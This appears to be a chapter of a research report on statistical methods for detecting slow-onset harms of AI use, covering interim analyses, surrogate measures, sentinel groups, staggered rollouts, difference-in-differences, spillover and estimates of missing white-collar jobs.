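Few researchers would wait nine years, or even two, before looking at their data, but each extra look raises the risk of a significant result arising by chance. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) shows that if two treatments are equally good, the risk of at least one such false alarm rises from 5% with one look to 14% with five, 19% with ten and 25% with twenty.

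*Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) illustrates this with a simulated trial of two equally good treatments. With 143 people in each group, treatment had succeeded for 45 in one and 29 in the other, a significant difference (p = 0.042). At the end, the gap was still 16 people, but the groups were much larger and the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.212).

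The usual remedy is to require stronger evidence at each look. For five looks, Pocock's method requires a p-value below about 0.016 every time. The O'Brien–Fleming method starts with a very strict threshold and loosens it to about 0.04 by the last look. It suits slow-onset harms better, because the effect is still tiny at the early looks and a lenient threshold would mostly produce false alarms.

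A sudden, severe harm needs a separate rule. *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* describes a large trial in which researchers watched continuously for intussusception, a dangerous folding of the bowel, and also planned formal analyses to show that the vaccine was acceptably safe. After enrolling 60,000 participants, they had not met their criteria for stopping, so they added 10,000 more.

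Some trials also stop early because they seem unlikely to find anything. Ciolino and colleagues describe a stroke trial that stopped for this reason after 1,151 of a planned 1,400 patients. That was reasonable because the outcome came 90 days after treatment. In a trial of a slow-onset harm, the same rule could be a serious mistake, since researchers should expect flat early results whether or not harm is developing.

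Alpha spending is a more flexible method that divides the 5% risk of a false alarm among successive looks at the data. Silva and Maro (2026), in *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data*, give a small example with two looks. They count illnesses in the 28 days after a vaccination and in the following 56 days. If the vaccine is harmless, a third of the illnesses should fall in the first period on average.

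1. The analyst allows the first look to spend up to 2.5%. Four people have fallen ill by then. The chance that all four did so in the first period is (1/3)⁴, or 1.2%, which is within the budget. The chance of three or more is 11%, which is too high. So only four out of four counts as an alarm.
2. By the second look there are seven illnesses. An alarm now requires five in the first period, which brings the total risk over both looks to 4.9%.

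Silva and Maro also show how corrections to the records can weaken the evidence for an alarm. If all four early illnesses set off the alarm and a doctor later changes the date of one, the alarm is based on only three out of four, which would happen by chance 11% of the time. They propose deciding in advance how many errors to allow for and setting the thresholds accordingly. Studies that use medical records to monitor AI's effects would have the same problem.

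Vaccine safety researchers often use the maximised sequential probability ratio test. In *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea*, Jeong, Cho and colleagues (2026) applied it to records of more than 43 million people. They used insurance claims from before the pandemic to estimate how many cases of each illness to expect after vaccination. For each month, they calculated how many times more likely the observed cases were under a raised risk than under the normal risk. They set the alarm threshold for this ratio to keep the risk of a false alarm at 5% across all the monthly checks.

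For myocarditis (inflammation of the heart muscle) in adults under 40, the alarm came at the end of September 2021, after 11 cases when fewer than two were expected. Korea's health authority recognised the link in March 2022, more than five months later. The method would have saved less time than that in practice, because Jeong and colleagues did the analysis afterwards and insurance claims can take three to six months to become available. Reports from abroad may also have led Korean doctors to diagnose the illness more readily.

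These methods work well for harms that follow a dose within days. More than three-quarters of the 18 surveillance studies reviewed in *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance* covered two years or less. A similar system might detect a rise in psychiatric emergencies soon after people start using a new chatbot. It would be much less useful for detecting a gradual loss of skill, which has no short risk period to compare with a normal period.

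Companies that follow their figures on a dashboard may check them at any time. Johari and Pekelis (2015), in *Always Valid Inference*, found that such unplanned checks can more than double the rate of false alarms in an online experiment with 10,000 observations. They offer p-values that remain valid whenever the user stops. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) covers a related family of tests that work like a series of fair bets against the claim that there is no effect. If the claim is true, a gambler who starts with $1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching $20, however long she plays. An analyst can therefore raise the alarm at $20 and keep the risk of a false alarm to at most 5%.

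*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) tested such a method on simulated surveys with no real effect, checking the results after every ten respondents from 100 to 2,500. The method's false alarm rate stayed below 5%, while ordinary p-values produced far more false alarms. However, these tests usually need more data to detect a real effect than a single test at a planned date.

### Watching many outcomes

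Testing many outcomes also raises the chance of a false alarm. If a study tests 20 unrelated outcomes at the 5% level and AI affects none of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. With five outcomes it is 23%, compared with 14% for five looks at one outcome. Repeated looks raise the chance less because each look includes the data from earlier ones, as the textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis* explains. Outcomes such as loneliness and mood also overlap, so in most studies the chance for 20 outcomes is somewhat below 64%.

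The simplest correction is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of outcomes. With five outcomes, each would need a p-value below 0.01, and the twelve-month trial would need about 1,600 people per group instead of 1,090. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict because it limits the expected share of false findings among the significant results, rather than the chance of any false finding.

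Zhao and colleagues used this procedure for most of their outcomes. Two weeks after the trial, people who had given up AI for 14 days felt more competent and more in control of their lives than the comparison group (0.18 SD each), although neither difference had been significant at the end of the trial. They suggest that some effects may take longer to develop. But testing several outcomes on several dates also makes chance findings more likely. After correction, the result for competence was fairly strong (0.022), while the result for control was at the significance threshold (0.050). Another trial would have to find the same delay before these results counted as good evidence of a slow effect.

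Subgroups multiply the tests further. Jeong and colleagues corrected for checking the data every month, but not for testing four illnesses across different ages, vaccines and doses, which gives as many as 144 combinations. If each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, chance could produce about seven. They found no alarms for heart attacks or for an intestinal illness chosen because vaccines were unlikely to cause it, so false alarms were probably rarer than that.

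Pocock advises giving one outcome priority and using the others as an informal check. This is harder for slow-onset harms, because nobody knows in advance which outcome will change. Researchers could still name one or two main outcomes before they start, treat anything else they find as a lead, and test it on people whose data they have not yet examined. A company that checked 20 outcomes every month for two years would run 480 tests. Without correction, it should expect 24 false alarms even if its product did no harm. *Safe, Always-Valid Alpha-Investing Rules For Doubly Sequential Online Inference* (2025) offers a method for this situation, in which an analyst follows many streams of data and may stop watching any of them at any time.

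## Can an early measurement predict a late harm?

Studies could finish years sooner if an early measurement reliably predicted the late harm. At Broadbalk, low soil pH gave about ten years' warning of the damage to the wheat, and the loss of calcium in the drain water gave about seventy. Measuring the loss of a protective reserve, such as the soil's calcium, can therefore give much earlier warning than measuring the effects that appear once the reserve is gone.

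Nobody has yet found an equivalent of calcium for people who use AI, but there are several candidates.

| Early measurement | Late harm it might predict | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Skill without AI | Serious mistakes when the AI fails | People may try less hard in a test without having lost the skill |
| Attachment to a chatbot | Use that a person can't control | Attachment also grows in friendships that do people good |
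| Number of people someone talks to regularly | Isolation | Someone may lose acquaintances but keep close friends |
| Willingness to check the AI's answers | Errors that nobody notices | Checking less is sensible if the AI has become more accurate |

Each of these early measurements is a possible surrogate for a late harm, but correlation alone does not justify substituting the measurement for the harm.

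### Prentice's condition

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out what a surrogate must satisfy. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, write his condition roughly like this:

*W* ⊥ *Y* | *S*, *X*

Here *W* is the treatment, *Y* is the late outcome, *S* is the surrogate, and *X* is whatever researchers knew about people beforehand, such as their age. The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and the bar means "given". The formula means that among people with the same surrogate value and background, knowing who had the treatment doesn't help predict the late outcome.

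Suppose some clerks use an AI assistant for a year, others don't, and everyone then takes a test without AI. If the condition holds, clerks who score 70 will later make the same number of serious mistakes, whichever group they were in. The condition fails if the assistant also causes harm in another way. For example, experienced colleagues might leave because the assistant has taken over their work, and the remaining clerks would have nobody to ask. Clerks from the AI group would then make more mistakes than their scores predicted.

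*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that the condition can fail even when the whole effect passes through the surrogate, because a hidden cause can affect both the surrogate and the late outcome. Suppose careful people score higher and also make fewer mistakes later. If the assistant lowers scores, a clerk who still gets 70 after a year of using it is probably more careful than one who gets 70 without it, and so will probably make fewer mistakes later despite the equal score. In bad cases, a treatment can improve the surrogate and worsen the late outcome, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox.

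### Combining several early measurements

A single early measurement rarely captures everything a treatment does, so Athey and colleagues combine several into a surrogate index, which is a prediction of the late outcome. The method needs one dataset from a trial that records the treatment and the early measurements, and another that records the early measurements and the late outcome for each person. The second dataset doesn't need to include the treatment.

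Suppose an insurer gives an AI assistant to a randomly chosen half of its assessors. After one year, the insurer wants to predict how many extra serious errors those assessors will make in year five.

1. An analyst uses old records from other offices to relate the early measurements to later errors. Each point lost on the unaided test goes with 0.3 extra errors per 1,000 claims in year five. Each percentage point fewer answers checked goes with 0.1 extra.
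2. In the trial, the assistant lowers test scores by 4 points and the share of answers checked by 10 percentage points.
3. The predicted effect is 4 × 0.3 + 10 × 0.1 = 2.2 extra errors per 1,000 claims.

The prediction depends on three assumptions. The trial's groups must be similar at the start, which random assignment ensures. Prentice's condition must hold for the early measurements taken together. Finally, people with the same early measurements and background must have the same late outcomes in the old records as in the trial, an assumption Athey and colleagues call comparability.

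To be comparable, the old records must also cover the range of early measurements seen in the trial. This is especially important when there is a buffer. An analyst with records only from fields between pH 6 and 8 might find almost no relation between pH and wheat yield, and wrongly predict that a fall to pH 4.5 would be harmless.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on GAIN, a Californian programme of the 1980s that helped people on welfare find work. A randomised trial in Riverside had followed 5,445 people for nine years, and the programme raised the average employment rate over that period by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers set the long-term results aside and tried to predict them from the first 18 months. They used records of 13,725 people in three other places to relate early employment, earnings and welfare payments to employment over the full nine years.

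The programme raised employment by 11.7 points in the first 18 months, and assuming that this effect would last would have given nearly double the true figure. The surrogate index gave 6.1 points, which was close to the true figure and would have been available seven and a half years earlier. But the index gave only 1.1 points after three months and 4.7 after a year. Without the nine-year results, the researchers would have had trouble knowing how long to wait before relying on it.

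Athey and colleagues could also check the assumptions against the data they had set aside. The 18-month index passed the test of Prentice's condition but failed the test of comparability, because people in Riverside worked slightly less in the long run than people elsewhere with the same early results. Without Prentice's condition, the data were compatible with anything from an 18.6-point fall in employment to a 12.4-point rise, so even the direction of the effect depended on the assumption. They suggest building a public library of indices that have matched the results of long trials, so that later researchers don't have to assume the condition without evidence.

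*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) reports a similar success in business. After the first month, a surrogate index gave estimates indistinguishable from the effect on actual revenue over 18 months. Choosing whom to target by early revenue alone was not detectably better than the company's existing policy.

The method is harder to use for AI for two reasons. First, ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022, so an analyst who wants to predict ten-year outcomes must use records of people who relied on something else, such as satellite navigation. Second, people keep using AI after the early measurement, and a test at the end of the first month can't capture what the next four years of use will do to someone's skill. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating for the Long Term* that a permanent change to a digital service violates the classical surrogacy assumptions for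 this reason. Analysts can still get an answer by adding assumptions about how the effect develops, but checking those assumptions also requires a long trial.

### How Google measured learned blindness to ads

If a search engine shows more advertisements, people may click on more of them at first and then learn to ignore them. Google's researchers call this ads blindness. They call the opposite change, in which better ads make people more willing to click, ads sightedness. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) describe how they separated this learning from the immediate effect of showing more ads. The learned change was often much smaller than the immediate effect, and the immediate effect shifted with the seasons and updates to the system. They found it practically impossible to correct for those shifts with a statistical model,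 so they changed the experiment.

Their first solution was to show both groups the same ads after the treatment ended. Any remaining difference in clicking had to come from what people had experienced earlier. This worked, but the researchers learned nothing until the treatment ended, which could take up to several months.

They then added a group to measure the learning as it happened. Every day they drew a new random set of browser cookies, which stood in for users, from a large pool that normally saw the old ads, and showed those users the new ads for that day only. On any given day, the daily group and the long-term group saw the same ads and differed only in which ads they had seen before.

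Suppose people who see the usual number of ads click on 10 per 100 searches. The daily group, seeing extra ads for the first time, clicks on 14, and people who have seen extra ads for three months click on 12. The extra ads immediately add 4 clicks, but learned blindness removes 2 of them within three months, so a one-day test would overestimate the lasting gain by a factor of two.

Hohnhold and colleagues followed ten changes to the ads in this way and found that users' willingness to click moved towards a new stable level, quickly at first and then more slowly. They also built a model to predict the learned effect from early measurements. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports that the main driver of the effect was the quality of the ads people had already seen or clicked on, judged by their relevance and the pages they led to. The model had very few data points because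 each one required a study of about three months, and it didn't cover changes to page design, which were much harder to predict.

In 2011 Google changed the auction that decides which ads appear, giving more weight to users' satisfaction after a click. It also roughly halved the number of ads on its mobile search pages over two years, and reports that this benefited both users and the business. An early measurement was useful because the researchers had first run long experiments to learn what it predicted.

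An employer could use the same design with an AI assistant. One group of clerks would have the assistant permanently, while others, chosen at random each day, would have it for that day only. Everyone would check claims containing planted mistakes. If the permanent group missed more of them, past use would be the likely cause. But clerks also get better at using a tool with practice, which could hide a loss of vigilance. Taking the assistant away from both groups for a day would give a cleaner measure of skill. However, the permanent group might do badly because the change unsettled them, whereas Google's users probably never noticed when the number of ads changed.

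### Fewer irregular beats, more deaths

After a heart attack, people whose hearts produce many extra, irregular beats are more likely to die suddenly. Certain drugs suppress these beats, so it seemed reasonable to expect them to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this in the late 1980s. It first gave 2,309 patients one or more of three drugs. Irregular beats, the surrogate for the risk of death, diminished in 1,727 of them, and only these patients were then randomly assigned to a drug or a placebo.

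The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) covers an average of ten months. Of 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide, 56 died (7.7%), compared with 22 of 725 taking a placebo (3.0%), or about one extra death for every 22 people treated. The researchers stopped both drugs but continued to test the third, moricizine, in a second trial. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* reports that they stopped this trial early too, because patients on moricizine had too many cardiac deaths in the first two weeks and there was little chance of a long-term benefit.

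The irregular beats did predict death in untreated patients, but the drugs must also have affected survival by some other route, so Prentice's condition failed. Milder events would have given no warning either, because the groups did not differ in fainting, heart failure or further non-fatal heart attacks, according to the final results summarised in the Heart Rhythm Society's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 1989*. The researchers found the harm because they counted deaths, and they still couldn't explain it when they published those results in 1991.

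A developer could make a similar mistake with AI. Suppose people who become attached to a chatbot are more likely to withdraw from their friends, and the developer makes the chatbot colder to reduce attachment. If users withdraw mainly because the chatbot takes up their evenings, attachment scores would fall but users would keep withdrawing.

### Engagement is a poor guide

Online companies depend heavily on surrogates because most of their experiments last only days or weeks. Sigerson and colleagues summarise a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities, who mostly agreed that long-run effects rarely have the opposite sign to short-run ones. In a review of 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of cases.

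This is reassuring for companies but much less so for people studying slow-onset harms. Two months is short, and the outcomes the experts had in mind were mostly commercial, such as how many people still use a service each day after six months. If a chatbot makes people dependent, high use after six months may be part of the harm. Companies also tend to end experiments with very large effects early, so the experiments that run long are not a representative sample.

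Some reversals also took longer than two months to appear. Facebook removed several quality checks, including one against clickbait, from the feeds of a random group of users. A month later, these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. Facebook saw the opposite pattern when it sent people only relevant notifications. Time spent on the service fell at first, but a year later it was higher than in the comparison group.

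Chatbot ratings have the same weakness, since the warm versions in the trial by Kirk and colleagues lost most of their early lead within a month. In the same trial, people assigned to personal conversations liked the chatbot more at first than those who discussed politics. This difference faded, but the gap in reliance, which included acting on the chatbot's advice and wanting to discuss problems with it, grew from 7 to 10 points on a 100-point scale. A company tracking only the ratings would have seen interest fade and missed the growing reliance.

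Time spent isn't a much better measure. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, how often people turned to a chatbot and how their habits changed seemed more useful signs of dependence than session length. Existing questionnaires on AI dependence also agreed poorly with whether participants considered themselves dependent. It isn't clear which is wrong, so researchers don't yet have a settled late outcome to test a surrogate against.

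Even a good surrogate can stop predicting the outcome once a company tries to raise it. Sigerson and colleagues give the example of a platform where activity after seven days predicts activity after sixty. If the company starts sending everyone a notification on day seven, activity that day will rise, but people will be no more likely to stay.

One small study has tested attachment as a surrogate for later harm. In 2024, researchers assigned 89 people to at least ten minutes a day of social and emotional conversation with an AI for five weeks, while 60 others carried on as usual. Attachment rose in the first group. A year later, Suh, Hadley and Saha surveyed 114 of these people for *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) and found no significant differences between the groups in dependence, loneliness or problematic use, meaning use that is hard to control and interferes with life. With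 so few people, the survey could reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more. The result still suggests that a rise in attachment over five weeks needn't lead to a large problem a year later, at least when the assigned use has ended.

### Polyps instead of cancers

A polyp takes roughly five to ten years to become a cancer, so researchers usually judge colonoscopy by the adenoma detection rate rather than by cancer rates. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that each additional percentage point of detection is associated with a 3% lower risk of cancer after the examination. If that association held for AI, the eight-point gain in the large meta-analysis described earlier would mean about 22% fewer such cancers (1 − 0.97⁸).

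That is probably too optimistic. The association comes from observing doctors at work, and those who find more adenomas may also be better at removing them. AI mostly helps doctors find additional small growths. Saridakis and colleagues report that, in the same meta-analysis, detection of advanced growths rose only from 11.5% to 12.7%. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* (Puig and Pellisé, 2026) discusses two trials in people whose screening test had found blood in the stool. In both, AI helped doctors find more small growths but did not increase detection of advanced ones. Removing extra small growths can also commit patients to more follow-up examinations. Puig and Pellisé look to large studies now under way to show whether AI reduces cancer.

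The same caution applies to evidence of harm. When unassisted detection in Poland fell by six points, the number of advanced adenomas found hardly changed, and nobody knows whether the adenomas that were missed would have become dangerous. The fall may therefore not lead to the roughly 20% increase in cancers that the association, taken at face value, would predict.

### Watching the people with the least buffer

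Researchers can instead measure the harm itself in a sentinel group, which consists of people or places where harm should appear first because they have little buffer against it. Woburn could have served as a sentinel for Broadbalk, since Woburn's soil had little chalk and its crops began to suffer within about ten years.

Sentinel groups can also make studies much smaller. If an assistant causes a harm of 0.05 SD in the average user but 0.25 SD in the most vulnerable, a trial needs about 6,280 average users per arm to detect the harm, or about 251 of the most vulnerable.

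Who has the least buffer depends on the harm:

- **Novices** have little skill in reserve and may never build any if AI does the work for them, as the Turkish mathematics students' exam results suggest. They are less suitable for studying how experts lose skills, because they have fewer to lose.
- **Adolescents** are still forming their habits and friendships, so a change in either could have lasting effects. They are also changing quickly for other reasons, which makes a comparison group essential.
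- **Isolated people** have few others to turn to if a chatbot lets them down. But a chatbot can't displace friends whom someone doesn't have, so people with several casual friendships may show that particular harm sooner.

There is little evidence to guide the choice of sentinels. In the survey by Suh and colleagues, loneliness before the study had almost no correlation (0.03) with problematic AI use about 14 months later, but with a sample of 114 people, the true correlation could be as high as about 0.2. Older participants reported more problematic use, but only three people in the sample were 25 or younger, and none were adolescents.

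The reasons people gave for using AI were more informative. Those who reported any use of it to escape problems or for company scored about half a point higher on a five-point scale of problematic use a year later. Suh and colleagues suggest treating such motives as an early warning. But they measured problematic use only at the end, so some participants may already have had the problem when they described their motives. The scale also covers using AI to relieve anxiety or helplessness, which overlaps with using it to escape problems.

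Sentinels may also be the hardest to keep in a study. Of the 149 people eligible for the follow-up, about a third of those with a mental-health condition didn't take part, compared with 13% of the others. Those who dropped out were also younger and more impulsive.

Harm in a sentinel group is a reason to look for the same harm in other people, but it doesn't show how large that harm will be. If sentinels have a fifth of the usual reserve and use it up in two years, others should take about ten years, but only if everyone loses it at the same rate, which is a strong assumption. Kirk and colleagues found that younger people were more likely to have used AI for companionship, so adolescents might show harm first because they use it more rather than because they have less reserve. Researchers should therefore compare sentinels with other people who have had similar cumulative exposure. A lack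 of harm among sentinels is reassuring only if they really are more vulnerable to that harm and researchers have followed them for long enough.

Because it would be wrong to give isolated teenagers a companion chatbot to see whether it hurts them, researchers can instead recruit teenagers who already use one, with consent from both the teenagers and their parents. They can then randomly assign half of them to a version with added protection, such as a daily time limit. If the protected group does better, the researchers have found both a harm and a partial remedy. They should decide in advance what results would make them stop the trial and offer everyone the protection. A company also should not use its most vulnerable users as an early warning of harm to everyone else and leave them exposed while it waits for more evidence.

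## How can AI's effect be told apart from other changes?

A change in a sentinel group is only a warning, because something other than AI may have caused it. This problem is worse in longer studies, because people choose how much AI to use and revise that choice as their lives change. Their surroundings can change too. At the Polish colonoscopy centres, for example, the mix of patients could have shifted just as the centres introduced the software.

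In a year-long survey of 114 people by Suh and colleagues, the share reporting a mental-health condition rose from 47% (54 people) in June 2024 to 68% (77 people) in August 2025. Participants who used AI more were no more likely to report a condition at the end, and Suh and colleagues could not explain the rise. Researchers who had only compared AI users before and after might have attributed it to AI. But the survey was small and measured conditions with a single yes-or-no question, so it doesn't rule out an effect of AI.

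As AI spreads, the people who don't use it also become fewer and less typical. Suppose 70 people in a village don't use AI. Sixty of them score 40 on a loneliness questionnaire, and the other ten, who rarely go online or leave the house, score 55. Their average is 42. Five years later nobody's score has changed, but the sixty have started using AI, so the average for non-users is 55. Non-users seem to have become 13 points lonelier.

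### Do chatbots make people lonely, or do lonely people use chatbots?

In August 2026, PhillyVoice reported that Character.AI users with small social networks had a poor sense of wellbeing, under the headline *AI chatbot companions could be making adults more lonely, new study finds*. That pattern would appear if companions made people lonelier, but also if people who already had few friends and low spirits sought out companions, which is called reverse causation.

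A panel study, which surveys the same people repeatedly, can help by showing which change came first. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over twelve months. According to Hedrih, 2,149 people answered at least one survey, and between 26% and 30% at any one time had used a chatbot socially, such as for company or advice on life decisions.

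People who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey tended to report more social chatbot use four months later. People whose chatbot use had increased also tended to feel more isolated in the next survey. Isolation and chatbot use may therefore each increase the other.

Folk and Dunn found the second result when they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, but not when they used a broader measure of social connection. The single question may have picked up a feeling that changes faster, or the result may be a fluke. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution. The Association for Psychological Science is less careful in *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, where it writes that even small increases in chatbot use "made a difference" to loneliness.

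Isolation that increases after someone starts using a chatbot may have another cause. Suppose a man's friends are moving away one by one, and his isolation score rises from 50 to 55, 60 and 65 over four surveys. If he starts using a chatbot when he reaches 55, two more rises follow even if the chatbot has no effect on him. Adjusting for his earlier score doesn't solve this, because most other people who score 55 aren't on the way to 65. Folk and Dunn asked about major life events such as breakups and relocations, but a list of events can easily miss a slower change like the gradual loss of friends.

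Surveys four months apart may also miss an effect that fades within days or takes three years to develop. Only 979 people answered all four surveys, so the results could be biased if the people who became loneliest were the most likely to stop replying.

The survey by Suh and colleagues is even weaker evidence about what came first, because it measured problematic AI use only once. How often people used AI accounted for about 18% of the link between strong motives for using it and problematic use a year later, and using it to manage feelings or overcome difficulties accounted for about 60%. But the final survey asked about frequency, purpose and problems at the same time, so some people may have turned to AI for comfort because their use was already out of control.

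Problematic use and loneliness were also correlated at the end (0.29), even though loneliness at the start had predicted almost nothing. This is slight evidence against long-standing loneliness leading to problematic use, but loneliness that began during the year could still have led to it.

Random assignment removes these doubts, but the trials by Fang and colleagues and by Guingrich and Graziano lasted only three or four weeks. Neither found a significant effect on loneliness. Suh and colleagues followed people for a year after a five-week trial. Those assigned to talk to AI were somewhat lonelier than the others a year later, but the difference was no longer significant after correction for the other outcomes tested. By then the groups also didn't differ detectably in why they used AI. Despite the long follow-up, the study tested the effect of only five weeks of extra exposure.

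### Withholding, delaying or encouraging AI

A company that wants to know how a chatbot's memory affects its users could maintain a difference in exposure by withholding the feature from a holdout group for a long time.

1. Before launch, it chooses 2% of users at random and withholds the memory feature from them for two years.
2. It gives the same surveys to the holdout group and to a random sample of everyone else.
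3. It compares people by their original group, including those who have stopped using the chatbot.

A holdout design avoids some weaknesses of ordinary trials. Mitchell and colleagues point out that trial participants have to use a chatbot on a schedule and may behave differently because they know researchers are recording their conversations. Users in a holdout group behave much as they would anyway, though the company would still need permission to survey them.

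The comparison assumes that the holdout group has no memory feature. If 40% of its members get a similar one from a rival product, the measured difference shrinks to 60% of the true effect, and the study needs 2.8 times as many people (1 ÷ 0.6²) to detect it. The comparison also measures only the effect of memory. Both groups have a chatbot, so harms from chatbots in general would not appear in the difference between them.

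Staggered release is easier to accept because everyone gets the product eventually. Suppose an education authority with 90 schools draws lots to decide which 30 get an AI tutor in 2027, which in 2028 and which in 2029. Each year it compares schools that have the tutor with schools still waiting. This assumes that waiting schools don't change in anticipation, for instance by dropping their own tutoring programme. After two years no schools are waiting, so the comparison would miss a harm that takes three years to appear. The authority could still compare schools with three years of exposure to schools with one, but that would show only the effect of the extra two years.

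The analysis can go wrong even if the release goes to plan. If the tutor lowers unaided scores by one point for every year of use, the first 30 schools and the next 30 will both lose one point in the second year, when the next 30 start using it. An analyst who used the first group as the comparison for the second would therefore find no effect. Schools that have just received the tutor should be compared only with schools still waiting for it.

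When researchers can't withhold a product because it is already on sale, they can randomly encourage people to use it, for example by giving half of a large sample a free subscription. Suppose 60% of that half then use the assistant daily, compared with 40% of the rest, and the half with the offer ends up 0.03 SD lonelier on average. The offer changed the behaviour of only 20% of people, so the estimated effect on them is 0.03 ÷ 0.20 = 0.15 SD.

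That division assumes that the offer affects loneliness only through use of the assistant, and that it doesn't make anyone less likely to use it. The first assumption would fail if the subscription also included a video service that kept people at home. The estimate doesn't cover people who would have used the assistant anyway, who probably include the heaviest users. Detecting 0.03 SD also takes about 17,400 people per group, 25 times as many as detecting 0.15 SD directly. And the offer must keep usage different between the groups for years, or the study will have the same problem as the five-week trial.

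### Comparing changes instead of levels

Often nobody has randomised who gets AI, so researchers have to compare places that adopted it at different times. Difference-in-differences compares how much each place changed. Suppose one school district gives all its students an AI tutor in 2026 and a neighbouring district doesn't. Students in both districts take the same test without AI just before the tutor arrives and again two years later.

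| | Score in 2026 | Score in 2028 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| District with the tutor | 70 | 64 | −6 |
| District without it | 66 | 62 | −4 |
| Difference | +4 | +2 | −2 |

Scores fell by 6 points in the district with the tutor and by 4 points in the district without it, so the estimated harm is 2 points. The 2028 scores alone would suggest that the tutor helped, since its district is 2 points ahead, and the change in that district alone would suggest a harm of 6 points.

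The estimate is right only if both districts would have changed equally without the tutor. Researchers can check whether the two changed equally in earlier years. If the first district had already lost one point more than its neighbour between 2024 and 2026, half the apparent harm could be an old trend continuing. Matching trends before 2026 would be reassuring, but they can't rule out a new event that affected only one district, such as a school closure in 2027.

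Slow-onset harms are especially difficult for this method. A sudden harm produces a visible break when the tutor arrives, whereas a slow one looks much like two districts drifting apart. If they would have drifted apart by 0.3 points a year anyway, the error is 0.6 points after two years and 3 points after ten. Waiting longer makes the harm easier to detect but also increases this error.

Researchers can look for such drift by testing an outcome that AI could not affect.

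1. They choose an outcome that would respond to the suspected confounder but not to the tutor. If they suspect rising poverty, it might be how fast students can run a mile.
2. They analyse running times in exactly the same way as test scores.
3. If running times also worsened more in the district with the tutor, they should doubt that the tutor caused the fall in test scores.

The Korean vaccine researchers did something similar by including an intestinal illness that vaccines were unlikely to cause. The check fails if AI does affect running times, for instance because students spend more time sitting at a screen. It can also give false comfort, because running times might reflect poverty but wouldn't reflect a shortage of mathematics teachers.

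### When one person's use changes another's life

Spillover occurs when one person's use of AI affects somebody else. Suppose a companion chatbot makes each student who uses it 1 point lonelier. Students also become lonelier as their classmates withdraw, by 2 points if all of them use the chatbot and by 1 point if half the students do.

A researcher might randomly give a chatbot to half the students in a school and find that users become 2 points lonelier and non-users 1 point lonelier, a difference of 1 point. But if the whole school used the chatbot, everyone would become 3 points lonelier. The trial misses two-thirds of the harm because the chatbot also made the comparison group lonelier, and adding more students wouldn't help.

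To measure the full effect, the researcher has to randomise whole schools. If some schools give the chatbot to nobody, some to a randomly chosen half of their students and some to everyone, she can also measure separately the harm from a student's own use and the harm from classmates' use. Non-users in the schools where half the students have the chatbot would be 1 point lonelier than students in schools without it, and only their classmates' use could explain the difference.

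Firms or towns are better units of comparison for effects that spread through work or local life, but it is hard to get enough of them. With four towns, one factory closure could decide the result. Effects can also spread between towns, because people commute and talk online with friends who live elsewhere.

Spillover can also make AI look better than it is. Suppose 100 people apply for 50 jobs, and a researcher randomly chooses half of them to receive an AI tool that improves their applications. If 30 people with the tool get jobs and 20 without it do, the tool seems to have raised the chance of employment from 40% to 60%. But if all 100 had the tool, there would still be only 50 jobs, so the overall chance of employment would be 50%, the same as if nobody had it.

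### The missing office jobs

AI's effects on one part of a national labour market spill over into others, so economists have no unaffected group for comparison and must estimate what would have happened without AI. *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, published in November 2026 by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the group RAISE US, made this estimate by extending the growth path of 2005 to 2019. Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that the United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the 33.4 million on that path. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The shortfall came mostly from reduced hiring rather than layoffs.

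The estimated shortfall in jobs depends heavily on the baseline years. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) gives 2.3 million, based on hiring between 2010 and 2019. Levanon, the Burning Glass Institute's chief economist, uses 2015 to 2019 in *Three Million Missing Jobs* and gets about 3 million. The estimates don't cover exactly the same jobs and dates, but the baseline alone can make a big difference. For a workforce of 32 million, assuming growth of 1.5% a year instead of Levanon's 1.9% would reduce the shortfall by about 840,000 jobs after six years.

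None of these figures is an estimate of AI's effect. The researchers who produced the 1.5 million figure say that higher interest rates and the reversal of pandemic hiring may also have contributed. There is good evidence for the hiring reversal in technology. Quartz (2026) notes that the heads of Meta and Salesforce admitted hiring too many people, and that those laid off had been in their jobs for about two years on average.

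Levanon disputes that this explains the whole gap. Information, the sector closest to technology, accounts for only about 246,000 of his 3 million missing jobs, while professional and business services account for about 2 million. He also finds that office employment had only just returned to its old trend by late 2022, so most of these sectors had not overhired.

Both points are weaker than they look. Many software developers work for consulting and computer-services firms, which official statistics count under professional services. Whether companies overhired depends on the same choice of baseline, since a peak that only just reaches a steep trend line could be well above a flatter one.

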